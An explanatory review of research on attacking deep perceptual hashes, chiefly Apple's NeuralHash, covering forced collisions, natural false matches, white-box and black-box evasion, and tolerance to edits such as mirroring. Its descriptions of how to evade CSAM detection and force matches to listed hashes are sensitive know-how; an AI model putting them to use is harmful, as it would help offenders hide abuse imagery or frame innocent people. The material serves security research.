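# Adversarial robustness of deep perceptual hashing: the studies that followed Apple's NeuralHash

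## How perceptual hashes work and how NeuralHash came to be tested

A perceptual hash function gives images that look alike the same or nearly the same short code. Online services use these functions to find copies of known images, such as copyrighted photographs, terrorist propaganda and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The service computes the code of every new upload and checks it against a list of codes for known images. The check misses a copy if its code differs too much from the original's, so some people may alter images to evade detection. Others might want to make a harmless image whose code matches a listed one. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a hash withstands both kinds of manipulation.

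Much of the research on the subject concerns NeuralHash. It is a deep perceptual hash, which means that a trained neural network computes the image features used to produce the hash code. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would use NeuralHash to check photos being uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. Less than two weeks later, outsiders had extracted the network from Apple's operating system, and anyone with a computer could run it and try to fool it.

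### Similar images, similar codes

A cryptographic hash also turns a file of any size into a short code, but changing a single bit of the file scrambles the whole code, which cryptographers call the avalanche effect. Cryptographic hashes are therefore excellent at recognising identical files, but they can't match a photo to a copy saved at slightly lower quality, because the file has changed even though the picture looks much the same. *Perceptual hashing technology*, an overview from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, accordingly matches cryptographic hashing to finding exact copies and perceptual hashing to finding very similar images.

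A cryptographic hash also gets much of its security from the avalanche effect. An attacker who wants a file with one particular k-bit code has to try about 2^k files, because a near miss doesn't help them find the next file to try. A perceptual hash can't have this protection, because small changes to a picture produce small changes in its code. An attacker can therefore tell whether an alteration helped and build on it. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer, then at Facebook AI, made this point in *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* (2020), a year before NeuralHash became public.

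Most systems compare two hashes by counting the bits that differ. This count, or its share of all bits, is the Hamming distance. The hashes 10110 and 10011 differ in the third and fifth positions, so their Hamming distance is 2, or 40%. The hashes of unrelated images should differ in about 50% of their bits, as two series of coin tosses would. The operator picks a matching threshold, which is the largest distance that still counts as a match. A threshold of zero accepts only identical hashes.

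The system can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a reported match between unrelated images, and the false positive rate is the share of unrelated images that the system reports as matches. A false negative is a missed copy, typically after a benign edit, which is an ordinary change such as resizing, compression or cropping, made without intent to defeat the hash. Raising the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, because the number of codes that match each listed image grows quickly. With 96-bit codes, each listed image has one matching code at a threshold of zero, 97 at a threshold of one, and 147,537 at a threshold of three.

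### From a photograph to 96 bits

NeuralHash first resizes the photo to 360 by 360 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 388,800 numbers in total. These go into a MobileNetV3, a type of compact convolutional neural network designed for phones. NeuralHash's version has about 1.8 million parameters.

Apple trained the network by contrastive learning, which uses pairs of images that are either two versions of one picture or two different pictures. Training adjusts the parameters so that the outputs for two versions become more similar and the outputs for different pictures become less similar. This method needs no labels for what the pictures show. Apple (2021) stressed in its review of possible threats to the system that NeuralHash was never trained on CSAM and cannot determine whether an unknown image is illegal. It can only indicate whether one picture is a version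 of another.

The network outputs 128 numbers, called features, which can be thought of as the coordinates of a point in 128-dimensional space. *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NEURALHASH* (Bhatia and Meng, 2022) describes the last step as cutting this space with 96 randomly oriented planes. Each plane contributes one bit, which is 1 if the point lies on the plane's positive side and 0 otherwise. The software computes these bits by multiplying the features by a fixed matrix with 96 rows and keeping only the signs of the results.

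In a toy version with two features and three planes, a photo has the features (0.9, 0.2), and the planes have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). Multiplying each feature by the matching number in a plane's direction and adding the products gives a sum whose sign shows which side of the plane the photo is on. All three sums are positive. If a small edit to the photo moves the second feature from 0.2 to −0.05, only the second plane's sum becomes negative, so the photo is now on the other side of that plane.

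| Plane | Result for (0.9, 0.2) | Bit | Result for (0.9, −0.05) | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.2 | 1 | −0.05 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0.7 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |

The hash changes from 111 to 101, a Hamming distance of 1. If the edit had moved the second feature only to 0.01, the hash would have stayed at 111, even though the point would have moved most of the same distance. This kind of hash stays the same when a point moves fairly far within a region, but changes when even a tiny movement crosses a border. The toy example also suggests how false matches arise, since every point whose first feature is larger than its second, with both above zero, gets the code 111, whatever the photo shows.

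### Did a match require identical hashes?

This design's tolerance depends on the matching threshold, on which published accounts conflict. Apple's overview of the plan, *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), states that a slightly cropped, resized or black-and-white copy "has the same hash" as the original, and illustrates this with a colour photo and its greyscale version, which share one NeuralHash. Apple planned to compare hashes through private set intersection, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only whether an item belongs to a secret set. In a blog post five days after the announcement, Caudill (2021) read Apple's technical document as requiring an identical hash, in contrast to PhotoDNA, Microsoft's older and widely used hash, which accepts similar ones. Bhatia and Meng likewise expressed the requirement as an equation in which two similar images must have equal hashes.

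*Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, a 2026 paper by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel of KU Leuven, tested NeuralHash under exact matching but remarked that Apple's documents also provide for near-collisions, meaning codes that almost agree. That reading is hard to reconcile with Apple's phrase "the same hash", and on balance the evidence favours a matching threshold of zero differing bits. Part of the confusion may come from Apple's use of "match threshold" for a different quantity, the number of matching photos (initially 30) that an account had to exceed before Apple could look at any of them.

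With a threshold of zero, an edited image matches only if all 96 bits stay the same, so any tolerance to edits has to come from the network. If the planes are randomly oriented, an edit that turns the line from the origin to the image's point by an angle θ flips each bit with probability θ/180°. An edit that turns it by 1.8° therefore flips each bit with probability 1%, and all 96 bits survive with probability 0.99^96, or about 38%. For a survival rate of 91%, the angle has to shrink to 0.18°. If the system instead allowed up to three differing bits, the 1.8° edit would still match about 98% of the time, but each listed image would have 147,537 acceptable codes.

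The matching threshold also affects how hard an attack is. Under exact matching, an attacker can hide a listed image by changing one of the 96 bits in its hash, but must get all 96 bits right to make an unrelated image match. A looser threshold makes it harder to hide a listed image and easier to create a false match.

### Attacks on hashes before 2021

Evasion means altering a listed image so that it no longer matches. A forced collision means altering an unrelated image so that it matches a chosen hash. A false flag uses a forced collision to make an innocent image or person appear to match the list, which takes much more than the collision itself, as the Apple case would show. The attacker's assumed knowledge also varies between studies. A white-box attacker knows the hash's internals, including the network's parameters, while a black-box attacker can only submit images and observe results.

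White-box attacks exploit a weakness of neural networks that researchers had known about for years. A small, deliberate change to an input can make a network go badly wrong, and an input changed in this way is called an adversarial example. Someone who knows the network's parameters can calculate, for each of the 388,800 numbers in the resized photo, whether raising or lowering it pushes the features in the desired direction. Each change may be too faint to see, but the combined effect is large because there are so many changes and they all push the same way. Random noise of equal strength has far less effect because its changes mostly cancel out.

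Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer applied this to hashing, aiming to find the smallest change r to an image x such that h(x + r) = h(y), where h is the hash and y is an unrelated image. A hash bit jumps straight from 0 to 1, so there is normally no slope to follow towards the goal. They therefore replaced the jump with a smooth curve during the calculation. They also noticed that an attacker can target an intermediate stage of the computation instead of the final hash. If two images match at that stage, they also match at every later one, so the attack can succeed without knowledge of the later stages.

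They tried this on nine 256-bit hashes, using pairs of photos from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. Six of the hashes came from deep networks, and the other three (aHash, dHash and pHash) are hand-designed. These three shrink the picture to a small greyscale grid and compute the bits with fixed arithmetic. An attempt counted as a success only if all 256 bits matched. The attack success rate was 100% for five of the nine hashes and lowest, at 94.1%, for a hash built on the older network AlexNet. Without any attack, images shared a code in 0.2% of cases for aHash and practically never for the rest.

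The hand-designed hashes, at 97 to 100%, did no better than the deep ones. Using a hand-designed hash instead of a deep network therefore doesn't remove the weakness, at least against an attacker who knows the algorithm.

How visible the changes were is less clear. The usual yardstick is SSIM, structural similarity, a score of how alike two images look, with 1 for identical images. For two images x and y,

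SSIM = (2·μx·μy + c1)(2·σxy + c2) / ((μx² + μy² + c1)(σx² + σy² + c2)),

where μ is the average brightness, σ² the variance of the brightness, σxy the covariance of the two images, and c1 and c2 are small constants that keep the division stable. The μ terms reward equal brightness and the σ terms reward light and dark in the same places. The score suits faint noise. It does not suit a shifted or rotated photo, which can score badly though a viewer would find it unchanged, as Bhatia and Meng point out.

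Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer called their perturbations minuscule. By their measure of raw pixel change, the perturbations were 0.001 to 0.004 for the deep hashes and 0.022 to 0.032 for the hand-designed ones. But the SSIM scores, where lower means less similar to the original image, were only 0.61 to 0.66 for the deep hashes, compared with 0.76 for aHash. The two measures rank the hashes in opposite order and neither shows what a person would notice, so any claim that an attack is invisible depends on the measure used.

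They were mostly concerned with poisoning, in which someone alters an offending image to have the same hash as a popular harmless one, then gets the altered image onto a service's blocklist. The service then blocks the harmless picture wherever it appears. They also found that some attacks also worked against hashes the attacker had not studied. None of this work involved NeuralHash, but it left little doubt that a deep hash would be vulnerable to such attacks if its parameters became public.

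### August 2021

Apple presented its plan on 5 August 2021. *Apple says new feature to find child abuse images doesn't create a backdoor* (Gurman, 2021) reported that the company defended the plan in a briefing the next day. The phone would hash each photo bound for iCloud, compare the hash with an encrypted list derived from the databases of child safety organisations, and attach the encrypted result to the upload as a "safety voucher". Neither the phone nor its owner could read the result. Apple's servers could open the vouchers of matching photos only after the account exceeded the threshold of 30 matches. Human reviewers would then look at low-resolution versions of the photos and send confirmed cases to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

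Apple justified its threshold of 30 matches with a test and a calculation. In the test, Apple compared 100 million ordinary photos with the hashes of NCMEC's collection and got three false positives. Another 500,000 or so adult pornographic images produced none. For the calculation, Apple assumed one false match per million photos, about 33 times the measured rate, and chose the threshold to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion.

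The arithmetic is correct if false matches occur independently at that rate. An account with a million photos would then have one false match on average, and the chance of 30 or more would be around 10^−33. With five million photos, the chance would still be well below one in a trillion. But this calculation covers only accidental matches. The independence assumption fails if someone deliberately makes matching images and sends 30 or more of them to a victim.

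On Wednesday 18 August a GitHub user named AsuharietYgvar published what he presented as a working copy of NeuralHash. According to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version Used...* (2021), he had reverse-engineered it from iOS 14.3, an iPhone system version that predated the announcement by months. Vice's *Apple defends its anti child abuse imagery tech after claims of hash collisions* reported that a first artificial collision followed within hours. Cory Cornelius had constructed two plainly different images with the same hash. By the next day others were producing forced collisions that looked much more like natural photos. Researchers in Darmstadt later measured how reliably such attacks succeed.

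The first tests also covered benign edits. Slashdot's *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* relayed the security writer Bruce Schneier's summary that the hash tolerated resizing and compression but not cropping or rotation. Apple had promised tolerance only of slight cropping, so the two accounts may not contradict each other. Both are consistent with a matching threshold of zero, where a single changed bit causes a miss.

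Apple answered that the extracted model was a generic version, not the final one meant for iCloud Photos. It added that the algorithm had never been secret and that its servers would check any account above the threshold with a second, undisclosed hash. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University and a critic of the plan, expected the final version to have collisions too.

He had good grounds, because Apple had advertised that the algorithm would ship inside the operating system of every phone, where outside experts could inspect it. A final version would have been as easy to extract as the generic one. The reply limits what the August collisions prove about the exact model Apple intended to use, but it gives no reason to think that model would have resisted the same attacks.

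A stronger point in Apple's favour was that a collision was far from enough to cause a false flag. *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, a blog post on Educated Guesswork, argued that the news was neither surprising nor a real change in the situation. Cornelius's two images matched each other, but neither matched anything on the list. To frame someone, an attacker would have needed hashes that were on the list, which Apple stored on the phones only in unreadable form. The attacker would then have had to place more than 30 forced collisions in the victim's iCloud library, get them past the second hash, and hope that a human reviewer would mistake them for CSAM. Evasion requires only that the first comparison fail, because no later stage of Apple's system would have looked at the photo again.

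### Collisions nobody made

The public model also let people outside Apple check how often unaltered photos collide, which can't be learned from forced collisions. In Roboflow's *NeuralHash collisions* (19 August 2021), Brad Dwyer, a cofounder of the computer-vision company, described hashing all 1.43 million images in ImageNet and searching for repeated hashes. Excluding byte-identical files, he found 595 collisions. Nearly all were between resized, recompressed or watermarked copies of the same image, which the hash is designed to match. Two were accidental matches between different images, a nail with a ski and a hatchet with a nematode worm. All four pictures had plain backgrounds.

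Dwyer put this at 2 false matches in 2 trillion pairs, judged it plausibly close to Apple's result, and wrote that NeuralHash performed better than he had expected. His count includes every pair twice, so the figure should be 2 in about 1 trillion. The comparison with Apple also depends on the length of NCMEC's list, which he did not know. At the corrected rate, Apple's test of 100 million photos would be expected to produce about four false positives if the list had 20,000 images, close to the three that Apple found, but nearly 200 if it had a million. Two collisions are too few to estimate the rate precisely. They do show that NeuralHash codes are far from evenly spread, because truly random 96-bit codes would produce an expected 10^−17 or so collisions in ImageNet.

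The KU Leuven paper shows that NeuralHash collisions are more common among photos of faces. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel hashed 202,599 photos of celebrities' faces and found 12 pairs of perceptually different images with identical hashes, the first after roughly 70,000 photos. An equally large set of photos without people had none. They describe theirs as the first demonstration of natural collisions in NeuralHash, but Dwyer had already found two. The higher collision rate among faces is new, though, at about 300 times the rate per pair in Dwyer's ImageNet photos.

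The cause seems to be that the 96 planes divide faces unevenly. Faces resemble each other, so their points probably crowd into a small part of the feature space, where many of the planes fail to separate them. In photos without people, each bit was 1 about half the time, but in faces, 30 of the 96 bits clearly leaned toward one value, and many bits were correlated.

The false-match rate for the celebrity photos is not a safe estimate for CSAM detection, even though CSAM often shows faces. At that rate, Apple's 500,000 adult images should have produced about six false matches against a list of 20,000, but Apple saw none. Portraits are unusually uniform, but they are also common on phones. Because the rate varies this much between kinds of photo, any single error figure for NeuralHash is hard to trust.

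Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also measured misses. They identified at least 4,629 of the celebrity photos that should have shared a hash with a near-duplicate, and report that NeuralHash missed 64.7% of them under exact matching. (Their printed counts, with 1,559 found, give 66%.) Some of these near-duplicates are separate photos in almost the same pose rather than edited copies of one file, so the percentage overstates how often NeuralHash would miss a copy after a benign edit. Even with a generous allowance for that, the result is poor for a function that Apple's overview described as giving visually similar images the same hash.

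According to the two researchers, Apple reproduced all of these findings. The company had already announced in December 2022 that it would not go ahead with the detection tool, as MacRumors' *Apple Abandons Controversial Plans to Detect Known CSAM in iCloud Photos* (2022) reported. NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, for a purpose the company has not disclosed. A revised version that appeared on Macs in early 2024 produced very similar false positive rates.

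## The Darmstadt study: NeuralHash attacked with full knowledge of the model

The forced collisions of August 2021 were single examples. They showed that someone with the extracted network could give two different images the same hash, but they didn't show how often this would work on an ordinary photo or how visible the changes would be. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) measured both on thousands of images in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*. Three of the four authors worked at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The group presented the study in 2022 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Besides forced collisions, the study covers evasion, benign edits and whether a hash reveals what a picture shows.

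All the attacks that adjust individual pixels are white-box, so they require the network's parameters. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues explained how they obtained these in a shorter companion paper, *Investigating the Risks of Client-Side Scanning for the Use Case NeuralHash*. (Client-side scanning checks files on the user's own device, before encryption or upload.) They extracted the network from a Mac and rebuilt it in software that can calculate how each pixel affects the output. They then hashed 100,000 ImageNet photos with both their version and a separately extracted copy, and only one of the 9.6 million bits differed. The attack results therefore hold for the network on Apple's devices, though Apple's objection that this was not the final version applies to them too.

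### How the attack measures its distance from a collision

An attacker who wants an image to have a particular hash has to know whether a small alteration brought it closer to that hash. Struppek and colleagues worked with the 96 numbers whose signs determine the hash bits, because the bits themselves change in jumps and are a poor guide. The size of each number indicates how much it must change before its bit flips.

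Their measure of error is a hinge loss, a standard formula in machine learning that penalises wrong answers in proportion to how wrong they are and ignores right ones. Let yᵢ be the i-th number and sᵢ the sign it should have, which is +1 if the target bit is 1 and −1 if the target bit is 0. For a hash of k bits, the loss is

L = (1/k) · Σ max(0, −sᵢ·yᵢ).

If yᵢ already has the right sign, then −sᵢ·yᵢ is negative and the penalty for that bit is zero.

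The toy photo with the hash 111 had the values 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7 before rounding. Suppose an attacker wants to change its hash to 101.

| Plane | Value y | Target bit | Required sign s | Penalty max(0, −s·y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.2 | 0 | −1 | 0.2 |
| (1, −1) | 0.7 | 1 | +1 | 0 |

The loss is 0.2 / 3, or about 0.067. If an edit lowers the second value to 0.01 and leaves the other two positive, the hash is still 111, but the loss falls to about 0.003, so the attacker can tell that the edit helped. Once the second value reaches −0.05, the hash is 101 and the loss is zero. The attack on NeuralHash works the same way with 96 values. At each step, it calculates how every pixel should change to reduce the loss.

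Minimising this loss alone could ruin the picture. The researchers therefore added a penalty for visible change, based on SSIM. The full attack looks for the image x that minimises

L(x) − λ·SSIM(x, x₀),

where x₀ is the unaltered photo and λ sets how much weight the picture's appearance gets. An attempt succeeded if all 96 bits matched the target before a fixed limit on the number of steps.

### Collisions with the nearest of 20,580 hashes

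Struppek and colleagues hashed 20,580 photographs of dogs as a stand-in for the list of illegal images. They tried to alter each of 10,000 ImageNet photos so that its hash matched one of the dog hashes. They succeeded with 90.81% of the photos, and the altered photos had a mean SSIM of 0.9647. Most of the altered photos contained patches of colour that were sometimes conspicuous but often hard to notice.

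The pictures look much better preserved than those of Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer, whose collisions on deep hashes had SSIM scores of 0.61 to 0.66. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Darmstadt attack was designed to keep SSIM high and was then measured by it. SSIM is also averaged over the whole picture, so one ugly patch in an otherwise unchanged picture barely lowers it. On the other hand, each attempt ended as soon as the hashes matched, and Hintersdorf and colleagues remark that running the attack longer might have improved the pictures.

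A more important qualification is that the researchers aimed each photo at the dog hash that already differed from its own in the fewest bits. If hash bits behaved like coin tosses, a photo's hash would differ from an arbitrary target in 48 of 96 bits on average, but from the nearest of 20,580 targets in only about 29. In the five collisions that the companion paper illustrates, the original and target hashes differ in just 18 to 22 bits. The attack still had to keep the remaining bits unchanged, but it had to flip fewer than half as many as it would have for an arbitrary target.

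How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who knows the list and wants a photo to match any entry on it would also pick the nearest hash, and a longer list would offer nearer ones. Outsiders could not read Apple's list, but Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest that an attacker could recover at least part of it by collecting illegal images and hashing them. Someone with only a few known hashes would have little choice of target, so the success rate could be lower and the damage to the picture greater. The 90.81% is a good estimate for matching some entry on a large, known list, but not for matching one chosen hash.

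The failures hardly hinder an attacker, who can choose which photos to alter and discard any that don't work. At the measured rate, 35 attempts would produce about 32 collisions, enough to exceed Apple's threshold of 30 matching photos if they all reached the victim's library.

The altered photos would also have to keep their matching hashes after a messaging service processed them. Each attempt stopped as soon as the hashes matched, so some of the 96 values were probably very close to zero, where a slight disturbance can change their sign. Resizing or recompressing the photo could then undo the collision. The hinge loss can include a safety margin that pushes the values further from zero, but the reported experiment did not use one. Its success rate therefore applies to the altered images before any such processing.

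### Evasion by a single bit

Hiding a listed image is easier because its hash can change to any other value. The evasion attack maximises the difference between the altered image's hash and the original's, again with a penalty for visible change. Struppek and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if at least one of the 96 bits changed, which is enough to avoid an exact match.

The geometry of the hash explains why this takes so little. If the 96 planes are randomly oriented in the 128-dimensional feature space, turning the line from the origin to the image's point by less than 0.1° is typically enough to cross the nearest plane and change a bit. An edit that turns the line by 0.1° in a random direction changes a bit only about 5% of the time, but an attacker who knows the network can aim straight at the nearest plane.

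The researchers tried three variants of the attack on 10,000 photos. The first could alter any pixel, the second could alter only pixels on the edges of objects, and the third started with a single pixel and added more until the hash changed.

| Pixels the attack could alter | Attack success rate | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.9999 |
| Only those on edges | 99.95% | 0.9996 |
| As few as possible | 98.21% | 0.9989 |

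When the attack could alter every pixel, the largest change to any colour value averaged about one of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, or less. When it used as few pixels as possible, it changed an average of 21.5 out of 129,600. In the example illustrated in the companion paper, all three variants flipped the same bit, and only the one that could alter every pixel flipped a second. This is what one would expect if each variant reached the nearest plane.

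The average forced collision altered a photo 29 times as much as the average evasion that could change any pixel, measured by the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. It also took about 1,190 adjustment steps, compared with five for the evasion.

These evasion results depend heavily on exact matching. If Apple's system was meant to accept near-matches, as Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel believe, it would still catch an image whose hash had changed by one bit. Struppek and colleagues therefore also ran a harder test, in which the attack had to change half of the bits. It succeeded on 100% of the images, with an SSIM of about 0.96. The hashes of unrelated images also differ in about half of their bits, so any threshold loose enough to catch such an image would also report a great many innocent ones. A looser threshold makes the attacker alter the picture more, but an SSIM of 0.96 suggests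 that the picture remains easily recognisable even when half of the bits change.

The result also weakens an argument in *Apple's CSAM detection technology* (Forsyth, 2021), an outside expert's assessment that Apple published with its plan. Forsyth reasoned that offenders could not find out which illegal images were safe to upload because the system would give them no feedback. That holds for someone who has only a phone, but someone with the extracted network can compare an image's hashes before and after an alteration. Under exact matching, a changed hash is enough to avoid a match, so they don't need to see the list or learn whether anything matched.

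### How NeuralHash responds to ordinary edits

White-box evasion takes some technical skill, but a hash can also fail because of edits anyone can make. Struppek and colleagues applied various edits, one at a time and at varying strengths, to all 1,281,167 photos in ImageNet's training set. For each edit, they calculated the average share of hash bits that changed.

The following table gives some of the results. The last column converts each percentage into a turn in feature space, assuming randomly oriented planes.

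| Edit | Bits changed, on average | Out of 96 | Turn in feature space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | about 2% | 2 | 4° |
| Rotation by one degree | over 5% | 5 | 9° |
| Shift by 32 pixels in both directions | about 11% | 11 | 20° |
| Mirroring left to right | 29% | 28 | 52° |
| Turning upside down by mirroring | 37% | 36 | 67° |
| For comparison: an unrelated image | about 50% | 48 | 90° |

Changing a photo's saturation or moderately reducing its brightness or contrast had little effect, which agrees with Apple's example of a colour photo and its greyscale version. But rotating a photo by one degree, which many viewers would not notice, moved its point in feature space by about nine degrees. Mirroring a photo, which preserves all its detail, moved the point more than halfway to that of an unrelated picture.

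Forsyth had written that simple operations such as resizing, cropping or compressing a picture would not change its fingerprint. But in the Darmstadt study, compression changed an average of two bits, so at least some hashes changed. The average isn't enough to work out how many. If two bits changed in every photo's hash, exact matching would miss every compressed copy. If 19 bits changed in a tenth of the hashes and none in the rest, the average would be almost the same, but exact matching would still find 90% of the copies. The actual result presumably lies between these cases. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel later counted exact matches directly in a test of near-duplicate portraits, and the share of misses rose from 64.7% to 77.3% when they blurred the faces.

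Apple's promise about slight cropping is harder to check against the Darmstadt figures because the researchers kept every edited image at its original size and filled any missing parts with black. Their cropped photos therefore had black frames. Cropping a photo normally produces a smaller picture without a frame, which NeuralHash then enlarges to its standard size. The share of changed bits rose as the researchers removed more of the picture, but the frame may account for some of that rise. The black corners left by rotation may have a similar but smaller effect. Mirroring leaves no gaps to fill, so its 29% figure doesn't have this problem.

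### Why the tolerance is so uneven

Struppek and colleagues suspect that the pattern comes from Apple's contrastive training, in which pairs of images define what the network treats as the same picture. If many pairs consist of a photo and a recompressed or recoloured copy, training pushes the features of the two versions together until compression and colour hardly affect them. The network may also tolerate an edit that never occurs in the pairs, but only by chance, because training doesn't reward it for doing so.

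Training also pushes different pictures apart, which could make matters worse, because the network can use any visible detail to separate them. If two portraits show similar people, one facing left and the other facing right, the network may learn to rely on the direction of the face to tell them apart. Mirroring a portrait reverses that direction. The designers could add mirrored copies to the matching pairs, but the network would then have to tell some different pictures apart without using left and right.

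This explanation fits Apple's threat review, which named transcoding, resizing and cropping as alterations that NeuralHash was designed to withstand, and did not mention mirroring or rotation. The explanation remains a hypothesis, because the study measured a finished network and did not retrain it with other pairs. If it is correct, the poor result for mirroring comes from a gap in this network's training, and other deep perceptual hashes could do better.

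The same can't be assumed for the white-box attacks. Ordinary edits cover only a tiny part of the possible changes to an image's 388,800 pixel values, and an attacker looks for a harmful combination that ordinary editing would practically never produce. A network can therefore be very tolerant of compression and still output a different hash after a change too faint to see. Adversarial training addresses this weakness directly by including deliberately manipulated images in the training data, and later designs adopted it.

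### Do the results justify a ban on deployment?

Struppek and colleagues wrote on their conference poster that NeuralHash and related systems "should not be deployed on user devices in their current form". Hintersdorf and colleagues added that such systems "do not (yet) provide a safe method for detecting legal violations". Their reasons were that the hash is easy to evade, that attackers could frame innocent people, and that governments or companies could use the system for surveillance. The experiments support some of these reasons much more strongly than others.

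The study gives strong evidence that NeuralHash can be evaded. The attack almost never failed when the attacker had the model's parameters, and the test with half of the bits shows that this success does not depend on exact matching. Mirroring an image requires no knowledge of the network and also works, because it changes about 28 bits of the hash on average. Compression and very slight rotation change only a few bits on average, so whether they work depends on the matching threshold.

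The authors extended this verdict to deep perceptual hashing in general, although they had tested only one network. The extension is reasonable for white-box attacks. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer had already forced collisions on six other deep hashes, and *Deep perceptual hashing is not robust*, a blog post from researchers at Imperial College London, reports successful evasion of another deep hash, one designed to recognise edited copies. Hintersdorf and colleagues argued that an updated NeuralHash would very likely have the same weakness, because an attacker could still calculate how each pixel affects the output. They considered running the network in a protected part of the device's processor, where the owner could not read it. They thought this would make such calculations hardly feasible but would not make the hash more tolerant of ordinary edits. It would also be hard to reconcile with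 Apple's assurance that outside researchers could inspect the matching software.

The experiment shows that collisions are easy to produce when the target hashes are known, but it did not test whether the altered images would get past the human reviewers or Apple's second hash, which the company had chosen specifically to reject such images. The poster's statement that attackers could frame innocent users is therefore a warning that goes further than the data, and the 90.81% is not the probability that such an attempt would succeed.

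Surveillance is a separate concern that hardly depends on the attacks. The researchers described two scenarios, neither of which they tested: a government could spread manipulated protest photos and then identify the people who saved them, or whoever controls the list could add non-criminal images to it. Forced collisions make the first scenario technically plausible, because they would let a protest photo match an existing entry. But whether anyone learned about the match would depend on the threshold of 30 photos, on the reviewers and on who could put pressure on them.

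The privacy argument had some experimental support. Struppek and colleagues tried to infer the kind of object or scene in a photo from its 96-bit hash alone, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel put the highest success rate for any category at 52%. This shows that a NeuralHash hash reveals something about the photo's content, though inferring a category is far from reconstructing the picture. In Apple's design, the hashes left the phone only in encrypted form, so this leak would matter mainly if someone gained access to the unencrypted hashes.

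The finding about evasion is well supported, but it doesn't settle whether a system is worth deploying, because the Darmstadt experiments don't estimate how many offenders would bother to alter their images. Forsyth described the share of known images that Apple's system would miss as "moderate", yet thought it nearly certain to detect any attempt to store many of them. The arithmetic supports him if offenders leave their images unaltered. If NeuralHash missed 65% of the listed images in an account that held 200 of them, about 70 would still match, more than twice the threshold. But an offender who ran the evasion attack on the whole collection would produce practically no matches.

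## The Imperial College study: what a looser matching threshold costs

The obvious defence against evasion by a single bit is to loosen the matching threshold, which makes evasion harder but produces more false positives. Jain, Crețu and de Montjoye, all at Imperial College London, measured both effects in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, which they presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2022.

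The Imperial group had in mind end-to-end encrypted messaging services, such as WhatsApp and Signal, where only the sender and the recipient can read a message. Governments, companies and researchers had proposed client-side scanning for such services. The study tested hand-designed hashes rather than NeuralHash, but the group extended it to a deep hash in the same week.

### The detection system and the attacker's goal

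The system that Jain and colleagues defined has a list of N images X₁ to X_N, a hash h, a distance d (usually the Hamming distance) and a matching threshold T. It flags an image X if

d(h(Xᵢ), h(X)) ≤ T for at least one i.

The system flags a photo if it matches at least one image on the list, so a longer list raises the false positive rate. If two unrelated images fall within the threshold with probability q, and the comparisons are independent, the system flags an innocent photo with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N, where N is the number of images on the list. When the list is long, this probability can be large even if q is tiny.

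The attacker has a listed image X and looks for a change δ that will

minimise v(X, X + δ) subject to d(h(X), h(X + δ)) > T,

where v is a measure of visible difference and X + δ must still be a valid picture, with no pixel darker than black or brighter than white. With T = 0, this is the goal of the Darmstadt evasion attack, which needed only one bit to change. With PDQ, a 256-bit hash from Facebook, Jain and colleagues tried thresholds of up to 90 bits, so it wasn't obvious that an altered picture could get past them and still look like the original.

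### A search that needs only the hash

The main attack in the Imperial study is black-box, so it does without the inside knowledge that the Darmstadt attacks relied on. It tries many small random changes to a picture, observes how far each one moves the hash, and combines the results into an estimate of the most effective direction. It then alters the picture slightly in that direction and starts again. In the published notation, it looks for the change δ that maximises

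min(T, d(h(X), h(X + δ))) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Because of the minimum, the attack gains nothing from moving the hash further than necessary. The limit ε on the size of the change to the image starts very low and rises only when the search stops making progress, which keeps the final change small.

This attacker still knows the threshold, sees the whole hash rather than only whether the picture matched, and can make unlimited attempts without the operator noticing. Jain and colleagues defended these assumptions by arguing that most proposals would compute the hash on the user's device, and that the attack also worked at thresholds looser than any operator would choose.

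The assumptions fit a hash on a company's servers less well. *The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (Douze, Tolias and colleagues, 2021) describes how a user of such a service can upload a picture, see whether the platform blocks it, change it slightly and try again. Each attempt gives the user a yes or no instead of a distance. Researchers also disagree about how well black-box attacks work under tight limits.

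### Results on five hashes

Jain and colleagues used ImageNet and removed every photo in which software had detected a face, leaving 1,187,974 images. In each of ten repetitions, they drew 100,000 of these at random as the list and another 500,000 to measure false positives, then attacked 1,000 of the listed images.

The Imperial College researchers tested five hashes: aHash, dHash, pHash, PDQ and a variant of pHash called pHash continuous. pHash and PDQ describe a picture as a sum of wave patterns, keep the coarse ones, and turn the strength of each into a bit. pHash continuous skips the last step and keeps the strengths as 64 ordinary numbers. The researchers chose four thresholds for each hash, from strict to very loose.

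The attack counted as a success if the altered image no longer matched its original. It succeeded on all 10,000 images for four of the hashes and failed on one image for aHash. The paper's headline success rate of more than 99.9% comes from these results.

The researchers measured the size of a change as the root mean square of the changes in pixel values, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The table shows the results at the loosest threshold for each hash.

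| Hash | Loosest threshold | Unrelated photos flagged | Attacks that needed a change of 0.10 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| pHash | 14 of 64 bits | 73% | 83.7% |
| PDQ | 90 of 256 bits | about 36% | 73.3% |
| aHash | 7 of 64 bits | about 24% | 87.2% |
| dHash | 12 of 64 bits | about 18% | 95.0% |
| pHash continuous | 1.6 | 14.8% | 100% |

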